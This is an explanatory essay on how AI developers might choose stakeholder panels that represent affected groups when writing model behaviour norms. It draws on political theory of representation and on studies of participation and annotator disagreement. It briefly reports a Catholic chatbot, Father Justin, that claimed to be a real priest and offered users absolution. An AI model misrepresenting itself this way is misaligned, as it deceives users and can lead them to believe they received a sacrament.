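# Choosing stakeholder panels that represent affected groups when AI developers set behaviour norms

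## What developers consult on, and what it means to represent a group

A stakeholder panel is a small set of people whom an organisation consults together because a decision affects a group they belong to. Companies that build large AI models have begun asking clergy, clinicians, advocacy groups and members of the public for advice on the documents that set out how their models should behave. Choosing whom to ask is difficult because a company cannot talk to every wheelchair user, Catholic or person with bipolar disorder, and the people it does consult will disagree with some of the others in their group. Political theorists worked on this problem long before AI developers faced it, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

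### Behaviour norms

A behaviour norm is a written rule or value that a developer trains or instructs its model to follow. OpenAI publishes its norms in the Model Spec, which it rewrote around five values on October 29, 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train its Claude models and treats it as the final authority on how they should behave. Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these documents, so if a panel gets the wording changed, the developer still has to get the model to follow it.

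OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides norms into hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. An unsuitable default is a bigger problem for users who don't know how to change it. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier edition of the spec, *Model Spec* (2025), that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

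A norm written for everybody can burden some people more than others. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an example, the part of the current Spec on requests that a user may come to regret, such as help with an angry email. OpenAI writes that "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

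For most people, this determines how much a chatbot fusses over an email. For someone with bipolar disorder, it also affects what happens when they ask, during a manic episode, for help resigning from their job or emptying a savings account. People with the diagnosis disagree about what they would want. Some write advance directives that tell relatives and doctors to overrule them in that state. Others have lived through forced treatment and don't want anyone, least of all software, deciding what they really mean.

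Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting fixed rules, and it gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a bad rule. It argues that training Claude to follow this rule even when the advice does not serve the person could lead to a broader habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. Claude therefore has to judge when to recommend professional help, and its judgement affects people in distress differently. A woman who has spent eight months on a waiting list for therapy may feel brushed off by the recommendation, while a man who has told nobody that he hears voices may need it.

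Some norms matter most to people who don't use the product. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which a norm protects a user's friend, Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. When ChatGPT drafts a birthday invitation, it should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety.

Employees write these documents. At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can comment or propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the final text, so outsiders can advise but not vote. OpenAI's argument for written norms is also a fair argument for consulting outsiders. The company says that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs a model should make.

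### Forms of consultation

Developers gather outside advice in several ways, and each supplies something different.

In a survey of the general public, many unconnected people answer the same fixed questions. The results show what proportion of respondents prefer one reply to another, or accept a proposed rule. OpenAI's public survey on model behaviour is an example. But if a group makes up one per cent of the population, a random sample of 1,000 adults will include about ten of its members, too few to show how opinion divides within the group. Respondents also cannot raise an objection that the survey's designers left no room for.

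Experts help developers predict the likely effects of a norm. When OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, it previewed them with the American Psychological Association and other outside experts. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) includes a commitment to treat teens like teens, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". The announcement lists psychologists, a network of physicians and a council on well-being among the company's advisers, but no teenagers. A psychologist can report the evidence on adolescent development, but a fifteen-year-old is better placed to judge whether a particular reply sounds condescending to someone that age.

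Developers can consult organisations and established communities to learn their worked-out positions, and sometimes to reach their members. Anthropic's meetings with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups are an example. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), the company wanted to learn from accumulated thinking on how good character forms. It did not ask anyone to agree to the constitution on a community's behalf. A church or a patients' association can state with some authority what it has resolved, but this may not match its members' views, since it also has staff, donors and a history of public positions, and members who joined for other reasons.

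A panel drawn from an affected group provides experience and judgement formed by that experience. Suppose a developer drafts a norm for questions about calories. Ten people who have lived with eating disorders could read the draft, try it on a model, and identify answers that would have reinforced their illness when it was most severe. They could also raise problems the developer had missed and debate how to fix them. However, they could not establish what share of all people with eating disorders would agree with them.

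The smallest such panel has one member, a single representative whose views the developer takes as those of the whole group. A token member is someone the organisers include so that the group appears to have a voice, but who has little chance to affect the result. A single representative can also be a token, but not if they have a real say over the text. Members of a larger panel are tokens too if nobody listens to them.

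### Senses of representation

The word "represent" has several meanings, and much of the confusion about panels comes from switching between them. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist, distinguished the main ones in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She was writing about parliaments and the theory of the state, but her distinctions also apply to panels. A norm that limits how a model describes strangers' faces in photographs, for example, protects the strangers' privacy, and it also matters a good deal to blind people who use a model to find out what is in front of them.

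On the *authorisation* view, someone is a representative if the people she represents gave her the right to act for them beforehand. If the members of a federation of blind people elect a delegate and send her to the developer with a mandate, she is their authorised representative. On the *accountability* view, a representative is someone who must answer afterwards for what he did. The director of a charity for the blind may never have stood for election, but he represents its blind members in this sense if he must report to them at a yearly meeting and they can dismiss him. Pitkin objected that both views are formal, because they define how representation begins or ends but not what the representative should do in between.

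*Descriptive* representation rests on likeness. A blind software tester whom the developer finds through its own contacts shares other blind people's characteristic and experience, so she stands for them as a sample stands for a population, or tries to, even though no blind person chose her. Pitkin granted that likeness can carry information about the people represented, but she doubted that it could be the whole of representation, since people can hardly be held accountable for what they are, as they can for their actions.

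*Symbolic* representation depends on what an audience believes or feels. A famous blind musician at the launch of the new norm may stand for blind people in the public mind, even if he has not read it. *Substantive* representation, the sense Pitkin thought most important, means acting in the interests of the people represented and being responsive to them. A sighted lawyer who has spent years on accessibility cases, and who checks her positions with blind clients, might do this better than the tester or the musician. She would be a proxy, meaning someone outside the group who speaks for it.

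A panel can easily have one of these relations to a group without the others. A developer that picks its own panel gets, by default, descriptive representation at most, because it chooses people for their likeness to the group, and the group hasn't authorised them and can't dismiss them. Such a panel may be adequate for learning where a norm goes wrong, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that blind people had accepted the norm.

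In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished three aspects of a person that a representative can represent: interests, opinions and perspectives. An interest is whatever affects a person's prospects or the means to her ends. Opinions are the values and priorities that shape her judgement of what ought to happen. A perspective is the experience and social knowledge that come with a position in society. People who share a position start thinking about a problem from similar points, but they may reach different conclusions.

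In the photograph case, blind users have an interest in full descriptions, but their opinions on whether a stranger's privacy should outweigh that interest may differ as much as anyone's. Many of them share a perspective, in that they know what it is like to walk into a room without knowing who is in it, and which questions come up in the first ten seconds. Young illustrated this idea of perspective with the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper whose contributors disagreed widely about politics but shared a standpoint and a sense of which events mattered.

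Young's distinction explains much of why descriptive representation can seem obviously valuable to one person and absurd to another. There is a good case for using it to bring in a group's perspective, because people who occupy a social position usually know things about it that outsiders miss. The case for using it to represent opinions is much weaker. A developer can't infer a woman's view of privacy law from her blindness, and can infer little about another blind person's view from hers.

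### Where the group begins and ends

An affected group is a set of people who share a trait or situation that makes a given norm matter to them in a particular way. Whether people form an affected group therefore depends on the norm as well as the trait, so left-handed people, for example, are not an affected group for most of what a chatbot does.

A norm can affect people outside the group it was written for. OpenAI's principles for teenagers clearly affect parents too, and they can also affect other adults. In the same announcement, OpenAI described a system that would estimate a user's age and, when the estimate was uncertain, apply the under-18 settings until the user proved they were an adult. An adult whom the system misclassifies as a minor is also subject to the teen norms, and an adult without the right papers may stay subject to them. A developer that defines the affected group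 as "people aged 13 to 17" excludes these adults from consultation.

Choosing participants by whom a decision will affect is circular. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends in part on who takes part in deciding. His answer was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in principle extends to nearly everybody. No panel can include that many people, so someone has to choose a narrower group, and in practice the developer does.

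Whoever writes the invitation to a panel also takes a side, perhaps without noticing, on who belongs to the group and how to describe it. A panel of "autistic people" may or may not admit those who have diagnosed themselves, and the two versions could differ sharply on whether a model should defer to clinicians. Some Deaf people regard themselves as a linguistic minority and would not answer an invitation addressed to disabled users.

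People who belong to several groups can go unrepresented in all of them. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the classic argument for this in 1989, using a lawsuit that Black women had brought against General Motors. The court would not let them combine race and sex in one claim, and their sex discrimination claim failed because the company had hired white women during the years when it hired no Black women. A developer that consults one panel on disability and another on religion can repeat this problem. A Muslim woman who uses a wheelchair could sit on either panel, but on each one the other members might treat part of what she has to say as off topic.

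### How often developers ask

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) found evidence that commercial AI developers seldom consult affected people beyond their own users. They compared what published guidance recommends with what practitioners do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and excluded anything written by companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to redistribute power over decisions, and 22 recommended it to foresee risks. To study practice, they surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

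Only 4% of the practitioners said they had involved the general public, although 28% acknowledged that their system affected it. For affected people who were not users, the figures were 11% and 32%. By contrast, 58% said they had involved typical end-users. This pattern is consistent with the practitioners' motives. They most often wanted to understand stakeholders' needs or concerns and make the product more usable, while 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system would affect. They also tended to consult people late, through tests of prototypes and usability, after management had decided what the system was for.

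The sample calls for some caution because 99 of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a platform of paid research participants. Its filters could not identify AI practitioners directly, so the researchers had to use screening questions. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This null result is weak evidence about the general public, since 4% of 130 is about five people. The survey covered AI systems across many industries and did not focus on the writing of behaviour norms, where the large developers may behave differently. Still, the gap between 28% and 4% is large enough that considerable noise would not erase it.

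A developer that decides to consult a group has to settle how far one member can speak for the group when its members differ. It also has to settle whether a panel chosen to span those differences represents the group any better, or only looks more representative to outsiders.

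## Deciding what one member can speak for

How far one panel member can speak for a group depends on what she is claiming. She might report that a norm has hurt her, estimate how many others in the group feel the same, or agree to the norm on the group's behalf. The first needs only an honest report, but the other two need support beyond her membership in the group.

### Three kinds of claim

A developer's norms might let a model play almost any character a user asks for, including a Catholic priest hearing confession. Something close to this happened in April 2024, when Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic belief, launched a chatbot called Father Justin. Users soon reported that it had claimed to be a real priest and offered them absolution, and within days the organisation relaunched it as a layman. The Church teaches that only an ordained priest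 can absolve sins, so a user who took such a conversation seriously could wrongly believe she had received a sacrament.

An *existence claim* is a claim that some members of a group have a certain experience or would suffer a certain harm. One member can establish it if she is honest and remembers what happened correctly. For example, a Catholic widow might report that she confessed to an AI playing a priest, believed she had been absolved, and was distraught when her parish priest told her she hadn't been. The developer may be able to check her account against the transcript. Her claim doesn't depend on other Catholics agreeing with her, so it still holds if a man in the same parish tries the role-play and finds it funny.

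One panel member's report that a problem exists can be enough to change a norm. If the harm is serious and the remedy is one sentence reminding the user that software can't absolve anyone, the developer hardly needs to know whether the problem affects one Catholic user in ten or one in ten thousand.

A *distribution claim* is about how many members of the group hold a view or share an experience, as when the widow says that most Catholics would find the role-play offensive. Her honesty doesn't make this claim reliable. Even if the developer had picked her at random from all Catholics, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would find it offensive would run from 2.5% to 100%. And the developer probably didn't pick her at random, since she came to its attention by complaining.

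A *consent claim* is a claim that the group accepts a norm or has agreed to it. The widow can accept the role-play norm, with its new reminder, for herself, but she can accept it for other Catholics only if they have authorised her by a procedure they recognise. A survey can't establish the group's consent either. If 80% of Catholics approved of the norm, the developer would have a well-supported distribution claim, but the other 20% would not have agreed to it.

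Organisations sometimes treat the fact that a technology would help some members of a group as if the group had consented to it. In *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society*, Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop of 53 people, about half computing scholars and half advocates for, or members of, communities that AI systems affect. They cite Chancey Fleet's objection that companies have used blind people's needs to justify the wide use of face recognition without consulting any blind people. The technology would surely help some of them, but Fleet points out that disabled people value privacy and freedom from surveillance as much as anyone, so its usefulness doesn't show that they agreed to it.

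### How well people know their own group

The widow has spent her life among Catholics, so she might still estimate their views better than an outsider would. But psychologists and political scientists have tested how well people judge the opinions of those around them, and the results are discouraging.

Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House published the best-known experiments in 1977, in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In one, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's", and to estimate what percentage of their peers would agree to do it. Students who agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who refused estimated 33%. Both groups were estimating the same quantity, so at least one group was far off.

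The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that such a gap need not be irrational, because a person's own choice is evidence about what other people would do. Suppose a student starts by treating every possible share of acceptances as equally likely. After observing *k* acceptances among *n* people, she should expect a share of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to accept. If she has observed only herself, she should expect two thirds to accept when she accepts and one third when she refuses, which is very close to what the students said. Their reasoning is defensible on this account, but a single representative's estimate is still only about as informative as a sample of one.

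People usually know something about others, but they don't use it well. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that participants kept relying on their own answers to estimate other people's, even after the researchers had explained this bias and told them how others had responded.

Professional representatives also make large errors about what their constituents think. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), used surveys of 3,765 American politicians from 2012 and 2014. Sitting state legislators and candidates estimated what share of people in their district supported various policies, across nine issues in all. Broockman and Skovron compared these guesses with estimates of district opinion based on large public surveys. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they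 were. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, even in the same district, and were often off by 20 percentage points or more. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found the same conservative bias in most of them.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians misjudge their constituents' views partly because of who contacts them. Republican citizens were especially likely to write to their legislators, particularly to fellow Republicans. The director of a patients' association could make the same mistake, because she mostly hears from members who go to meetings or have a complaint. Neither study tested people like her, though, and someone who moderates the only online forum for a rare disease might know its members' views very well. When a representative says "most of us think", the developer should ask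 how she knows and treat the claim as a guess to check.

### The case for a single representative

A developer can still consult one person, provided it wants the right things from her. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge made an influential case for including members of a group in legislatures. Her answer to the title's question was a "contingent yes". She argued that this descriptive representation has drawbacks, which are most worth accepting in four situations. Two of these, distrust and interests that nobody has yet put into words, affect the quality of discussion, so they also apply to advice on behaviour norms.

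When one group has long dominated another, people communicate badly across the divide, and shared experience helps. Mansbridge cites data showing that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if that representative was Black. A replication found no such pattern for women, so the size of the benefit depends on the group. She also describes how Birch Bayh, a senator who supported the Equal Rights Amendment, proposed alternative wording for it in the early 1970s. The campaigners distrusted him, especially after one of his young staffers reportedly called them "hysterical", and they rejected the wording, which Mansbridge believes might have saved the amendment. She thinks they would have listened to a woman senator, although this can't be tested. Similarly, the widow might tell another Catholic about her false absolution long before she would tell a company's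 researcher.

Mansbridge calls interests "uncrystallised" when an issue is so new that candidates and parties have not taken positions on it. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag by attaching an amendment to an unrelated bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, noticed the amendment and persuaded enough colleagues to change their positions to defeat it. She had almost certainly never campaigned on the issue, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. Many questions about model behaviour are uncrystallised in this way. Few Catholics have a settled view on whether a model should play a priest, for example, so a developer would learn little from asking for the group's position. A perceptive Catholic panel member who read the draft norms could notice problems that nobody had yet raised.

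In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge adds that shared experience also helps in negotiation, because a representative can find in herself interests that the group has never stated and weigh them roughly as its members would. Introspection can help her discover a possible concern, but it is a poor way to judge how many people share it. In 1981, an Illinois legislator told Mansbridge that he knew how his constituents felt about the Equal Rights Amendment because they had grown up and worked as he had. The politicians in Broockman and Skovron's study may well have felt equally sure of their constituents' views.

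Having one representative also has practical advantages. Someone who advises a developer for several years learns how it tests drafts and remembers what it promised last time. A small group also has few people to spare. If a language has 300 adult speakers, a panel of twelve takes up 4% of them, and a dozen companies may want panels. Participants in the workshop that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe complained of constant requests for unpaid advice that researchers then ignored. Relying on one person spares the rest of the group, though she then bears the whole burden.

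Mansbridge concedes that, in theory, a deliberation needs only one person to supply a perspective, since the aim is to get the information into the discussion. In practice she wants several, because they can develop ideas together, back each other up when they say something unpopular, and cover more committees. Most importantly, they can show how the group disagrees. She argues that Congress represented Black Americans better with both William Gray and George Crockett than it would have with only one of them. Gray had declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee, and Crockett had condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa.

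### Why the choice of member matters

Mansbridge regards essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody outside it can have, as the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group. This assumption tends to hide minorities within the group. In one of her examples, an Illinois commission on the status of women debated a sexual assault bill that would have required a man accused of rape to prove that the woman had consented. Black women had reasons to worry about this requirement that white women did not, given the history of lynching and the unequal conviction of Black men. One of the commission's 16 members was a Black woman, and Mansbridge could not tell how deeply the commission discussed those reasons, if at all.

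She suggests reducing essentialism by giving specific, historical reasons for including a group. A developer could say that it invited a Catholic because the norm concerns a Catholic sacrament and its own staff had missed the problem, without implying that Catholics think alike. Iris Marion Young proposed a more direct remedy, which was to have several people bring a group's perspective to the discussion instead of one. Hearing them disagree would make listeners less likely to mistake one woman's opinion for that of women in general.

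One member can be enough when the developer only needs to know that something happened to someone in the group. A widow, for example, can report that she was misled without two other widows confirming it. But her account can't show how common that experience is. This is still true even though finding three members is harder for a small group, and three from the same parish may represent no more of the group than one would.

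In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She argued that a speaker's social position affects both what she says and how others hear it, so a privileged speaker can further silence the people she means to help. But Alcoff also rejected speaking only for oneself, because it abandons people who need an advocate and because everyone's words affect other people. She proposed instead that speakers examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, accept responsibility for it, and look at the effects it actually has.

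One of Alcoff's examples of useful speech on behalf of others was Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya activist whose 1983 memoir drew international attention to massacres in Guatemala. Menchú presented her life as the story of all poor Guatemalans. In 1999, the anthropologist David Stoll reported that she had not seen some of the events she described as an eyewitness. The army had nonetheless killed members of her family, and a truth commission backed by the United Nations documented atrocities on a huge scale, also in 1999. Stoll's work damaged Menchú's credibility as an eyewitness, but it did not refute the existence claim that massacres took place, which many other people could support. The claim that all poor Guatemalans shared her politics was a distribution claim, which one person's memoir could not establish even if every detail were accurate.

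AI projects often speak for others without much scrutiny. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that projects short of time and money used human and algorithmic proxies in place of the people concerned. A human proxy can at least relay an existence claim, as a parish priest might after three parishioners tell him about the same chatbot. A language model playing a Catholic widow may suggest a harm worth investigating, but it is not reporting anyone's actual experience.

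In *Preferable Descriptive Representatives* (2002), Suzanne Dovi objected that supporters of descriptive representation had recommended quotas and redrawn districts without saying which members of a group should fill the seats. She proposed preferring people who have strong mutual relationships with the group's dispossessed subgroups. The representative must see her fate as tied to theirs, and they must recognise her as one of their own. By this test, a developer worried about chatbots role-playing confession should prefer a woman who visits housebound parishioners to a theology professor. The visitor knows people who might confess to a chatbot because no priest has come for a month, though the professor may write better comments.

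The objection that outsiders should not rank a group's members has some force when a developer uses Dovi's test to overrule a delegate the group has elected. It is much weaker when the developer issues the invitations itself, because the developer is then choosing among members anyway. Without a stated criterion, it will probably choose people who are easy to find and pleasant to work with.

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls that a white journalist called Helen offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. The story concerned people in a poor, segregated community, and Táíwò, a professor, had not grown up in one either. He points out that what had made his life different from theirs also made people likely to offer him things on their behalf. Education, money and immigration rules affect who gets into influential rooms, so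 the members of a group who get there are often unrepresentative in the respects that matter. When others in the room defer to them, the group's most advantaged people set its agenda, which Táíwò calls "elite capture".

The workshop participants also said that researchers repeatedly ask the same few people to speak for a community, and that those people's views may be closer to the researchers' own.

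Táíwò admits that deference is often better than what came before it, and that the person receiving it may well know more than anyone else present. So a developer shouldn't ignore the member it has. He proposes building new rooms, and illustrates this with Flint, Michigan, where the tap water became discoloured and foul-smelling after the city changed its source. Officials insisted that it was safe, and a state report put lead within federal limits, but only because it had left out two contaminated samples. Residents distributed test kits to their neighbours and worked with scientists who had laboratories. Their brown water had already shown that something was wrong in some homes, but they needed samples from many others to prove how widespread the lead was.

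### Spokespeople whom nobody chose

A developer may intend to hear only about one woman's own experience and still turn her into a spokesperson. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin uses the term "informal political representatives" for people whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for a group, although no systematic election or selection procedure gave them that role. An audience can put someone in this position by treating her as a credible source on what the group wants, relying on her testimony to understand the group, attributing her statements to it, or inviting her to stand in for it when its interests are at stake. On Salkin's account, any one of these is enough, whether or not the speaker intended it or the group authorised it.

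*The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021) distinguishes volunteers from people who become representatives unwillingly or unknowingly. One participant in the workshop said researchers had listed their organisation as a collaborator in a proposal without contacting it. The widow would be in a similar position if she reported a bug and later read that the developer had revised its role-play norm "in consultation with the Catholic community".

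Salkin argues that such people acquire duties once they have the power to influence how an audience sees the group, even if they never wanted that power. The duties are *pro tanto*, meaning that they carry real weight but other considerations can outweigh them. *Democracy within, justice without* divides them into "democracy within" duties, which concern how the representative treats and relates to the people she represents, and "justice without" duties, which concern how well her actions advance the aims of the representation. The two kinds can conflict. Consulting other parishioners would serve the first, but if the developer closes comments on Friday, the widow may do more for them by writing alone tonight.

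For someone in her position, the duties could be fairly light. She could say which of her remarks come from her own experience and which are guesses about other Catholics, mention the disagreements she knows of, and tell people in her parish what she said. She should be especially careful with concessions. If she remarks that a warning label would probably be enough, the developer may record this as what Catholics will settle for, and other parishioners could find it hard to reopen the matter. She can also decline the role, which Salkin thinks is appropriate in most cases. Someone who has publicly offered to represent a group is less free to refuse.

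Sceptics object that nobody authorises informal representatives or holds them to account, and that the practice is inegalitarian and can oppress the people it is meant to help. Salkin takes these dangers seriously but defends the practice because oppressed groups may have no formal representation. The developer can remove much of the danger by quoting the widow as one user and asking her before describing her as anything more.

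### Bishops and elected governments

Some people have the authority to speak for a body whose members disagree. Because of his office, a Catholic bishop can tell a developer what the Church teaches about confession, whatever the people in his diocese think. If the Church's position is that no software can give absolution, one bishop is enough to establish it, and a poll of churchgoers would be the wrong way to find out.

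The bishop's authority doesn't extend to describing what Catholics believe or want. The Church has taught for decades that artificial contraception is wrong, but in a February 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 83% of American Catholics said the Church should allow it. In the same survey, 64% wanted the Church to ordain women as priests and 54% wanted it to recognise the marriages of gay and lesbian couples. These questions were about what the Church should do, so a Catholic could want a change and still accept the bishop's right to state current teaching. But if a developer asked only the bishop and had its model treat Catholic users as opposed to contraception, the model would be wrong about many of them.

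It is harder to say whether a bishop can consent on behalf of lay Catholics, since the pope appoints him without their vote. Many of them accept this as part of belonging to the Church, which gives him a plausible claim to agree for them to a norm about depicting the sacraments. His claim is weaker for a norm about a model's answers on birth control, which many of them regard as their own business. A Catholic who has stopped practising may not think he speaks for her at all. Anthropic avoided the problem by not asking the clergy it met for this kind of consent.

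Elected Indigenous governments have a stronger claim to speak for their members, who vote for them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises Indigenous peoples' right to take part in decisions through representatives they choose by their own procedures. The declaration addresses states, but a company that wanted a nation's agreement to a norm, such as whether a model may retell its ceremonial stories, would have little excuse for choosing a friendlier member instead. Mansbridge took a similar view in her 2023 article, agreeing with Lara Greaves and Jennifer Curtin that where a treaty gives a group a specific right of representation and doesn't violate human rights, members of that group should "always" represent it. She wrote that her four contingencies are close to irrelevant in that setting.

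The developer has to find out which body has authority over the matter. In British Columbia, the company behind the Coastal GasLink pipeline signed agreements with the elected councils of all 20 First Nations along its route, several of them Wet'suwet'en. Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs opposed the pipeline, arguing that the councils, created by Canada's Indian Act, had authority over the reserves but not over the nation's much larger traditional territory. Each side had supporters within the nation. Each body could also point to a procedure that many members accepted, so the company had valid signatures but not the agreement of everyone entitled to give it.

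When a council has a clear mandate, disagreement among the nation's members doesn't invalidate its consent. It can bind the nation to an agreement that 40% of members dislike, provided the matter falls within its powers and members can challenge or replace the council. A parliament can likewise ratify a treaty that many citizens oppose. The developer could then truthfully announce that the nation's government had agreed to the norm. Announcing that the nation's members approved would be a distribution claim, meaning a claim about how views are spread among them, and the council's signature would be no evidence for it.

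## Finding the differences inside a group

A panel can reflect the disagreements inside a group only if the developer knows roughly what members disagree about before choosing the panel. Otherwise, the developer will probably choose people by age, gender and ethnicity, which are easy to record but may have little to do with how people judge the norm. Within-group variation means the differences in experience and judgement among members of one affected group. A developer can map it with a draft norm, two lists and some interviews.

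### Mapping the group before choosing the panel

Suppose a developer drafts a norm that forbids its model from calculating insulin doses and requires it to refer users to a clinician instead. The affected group is people with diabetes who take insulin.

The developer should start by listing the ways the norm could affect people. It might prevent a fatal arithmetic error, but it might also leave a user without help at two in the morning, insult a woman who has worked out her own doses for thirty years, or send a worried user to a worse website.

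Next, the developer lists the experiences that would make each of these effects larger or smaller. Severity matters because someone who has passed out from low blood sugar may fear a wrong dose more than someone who never has. So does age, because a student who has just left home and an eighty-year-old with failing eyesight need different kinds of help. Class matters because an uninsured American who rations his insulin may have no clinician to go back to, and language because a patient who can't read her clinic's leaflets may rely on the model to explain them. People also differ in how involved they are, since a man diagnosed last month knows only his own case, while the organiser of a support group has heard about hundreds.

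A behaviour that helps most members of a group can harm those who also belong to a second group. Most users with type 1 diabetes would welcome help with adjusting insulin doses, but it could be dangerous for those who also have an eating disorder and skip insulin to lose weight. At the workshop that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe, a participant mentioned a deaf woman who could get updates on her place on a kidney transplant list only by phone. Separate panels on deafness and transplants could both miss this problem. The workshop's report warns collaborators that "no group is a monolith" and recommends research that maps such harms.

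Both lists are still guesses by the developer's staff, so the next step is to test them in open interviews with members of the group. The questions should let people raise differences that the staff did not think of. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people judge slurs that their own communities have reclaimed, is a good example. The interviewers asked people how they had experienced their identities while growing up, how their communities had influenced them, and how they had arrived at their own rules for using the word. A developer could similarly ask a man with diabetes how he learned to calculate doses, whose calculations he trusts, and what he would have wanted from a model on his worst night. The developer should show him the draft norm only at the end, because people who see a draft first tend to comment on its wording.

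The developer can stop interviewing when several interviews in a row add nothing new, provided it has looked for people who differ from each other. Interviews with similar people, such as ten members of one support group, will stop adding anything new quite quickly.

Finally, the developer keeps only the lines along which judgements differ. It can ask every interviewee to judge the same twenty replies, only some of which follow the draft norm. If people who have passed out from low blood sugar judge the replies much as others do, the developer can drop that line, however important the experience was to them. It has to drop some lines because six lines with two values each make 64 combinations, far more than a panel has seats. But a few interviews will reveal only large differences, so the developer should be slow to drop a line that interviewees raised themselves and gave good reasons for.

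### Krippendorff's alpha

Comparing judgements requires a measure of agreement, and the share of replies on which people agree can be misleading. Two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never object to the same reply. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

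Observed disagreement is how often two people's judgements of the same reply differ. Expected disagreement is how often two judgements drawn at random from all the judgements would differ, regardless of which reply each was about. In the invented example below, there are two pairs of interviewees and each person judges ten replies, which gives 20 judgements per pair.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
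| Both accept the reply | 6 | 8 |
| Both reject it | 2 | 0 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Observed disagreement | 2/10 = 0.200 | 2/10 = 0.200 |
| Judgements that accept / reject | 14 / 6 | 18 / 2 |
| Expected disagreement | (2 × 14 × 6)/(20 × 19) = 0.442 | (2 × 18 × 2)/(20 × 19) = 0.189 |
| Alpha | 1 − 0.200/0.442 = 0.55 | 1 − 0.200/0.189 = −0.06 |

Both pairs agree on eight replies out of ten. In pair 1, the two people mostly object to the same replies, so alpha is 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. In pair 2, each person rejects one reply that the other accepts, and alpha is slightly below zero, meaning they disagree a little more than chance would predict. With more than two people, the calculation uses every pair of people, and on a five-point scale it can count a large gap as a worse disagreement than a small one.

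Researchers conventionally treat an alpha of 0.80 as high. This standard suits people who are supposed to apply the same instructions in the same way. A developer mapping a group wants to know where people differ, so a low alpha is a finding and doesn't mean anyone did the job badly. Pair 2 also shows a weakness of the measure. When nearly all the judgements are the same, one or two disagreements can make alpha fall sharply, so the developer should also look at the raw counts and include replies likely to divide people.

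### Disagreement about reclaimed slurs

Chance and colleagues tested the common assumption that members of a targeted group will give reliable judgements about language aimed at it. They studied the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur for gay men). These are reclaimed slurs, insults that some of the people they target now use for themselves out of pride or camaraderie. Social media moderation software often removes posts containing these words whoever wrote them, and developers have tried to fix this by asking members of the targeted groups to label examples.

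The researchers recruited through the channels of Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three organisations for people who work in AI. Respondents filled in a screening form and chose the slur they felt most comfortable judging. Of the 54 people who returned the form, 21 finished the task and received a $45 gift card. The researchers chose 100 posts for each slur from a set of about 12,000. Participants judged whether each use was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what the context was. They also said whether they would want software to report the post as hate speech, both if its author belonged to the group and if not.

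Agreement was low for all three words, with alphas of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Each figure roughly matches the word's average alpha across the seven questions. One question, about secondary context, was optional, and many people skipped it. Leaving it out raises the averages a little, but none exceeds 0.24. People agreed most about whether a use of the b-word was derogatory, with an alpha of 0.33. They agreed very little about which kind of reclamation was present, and merging the two kinds into one barely raised agreement.

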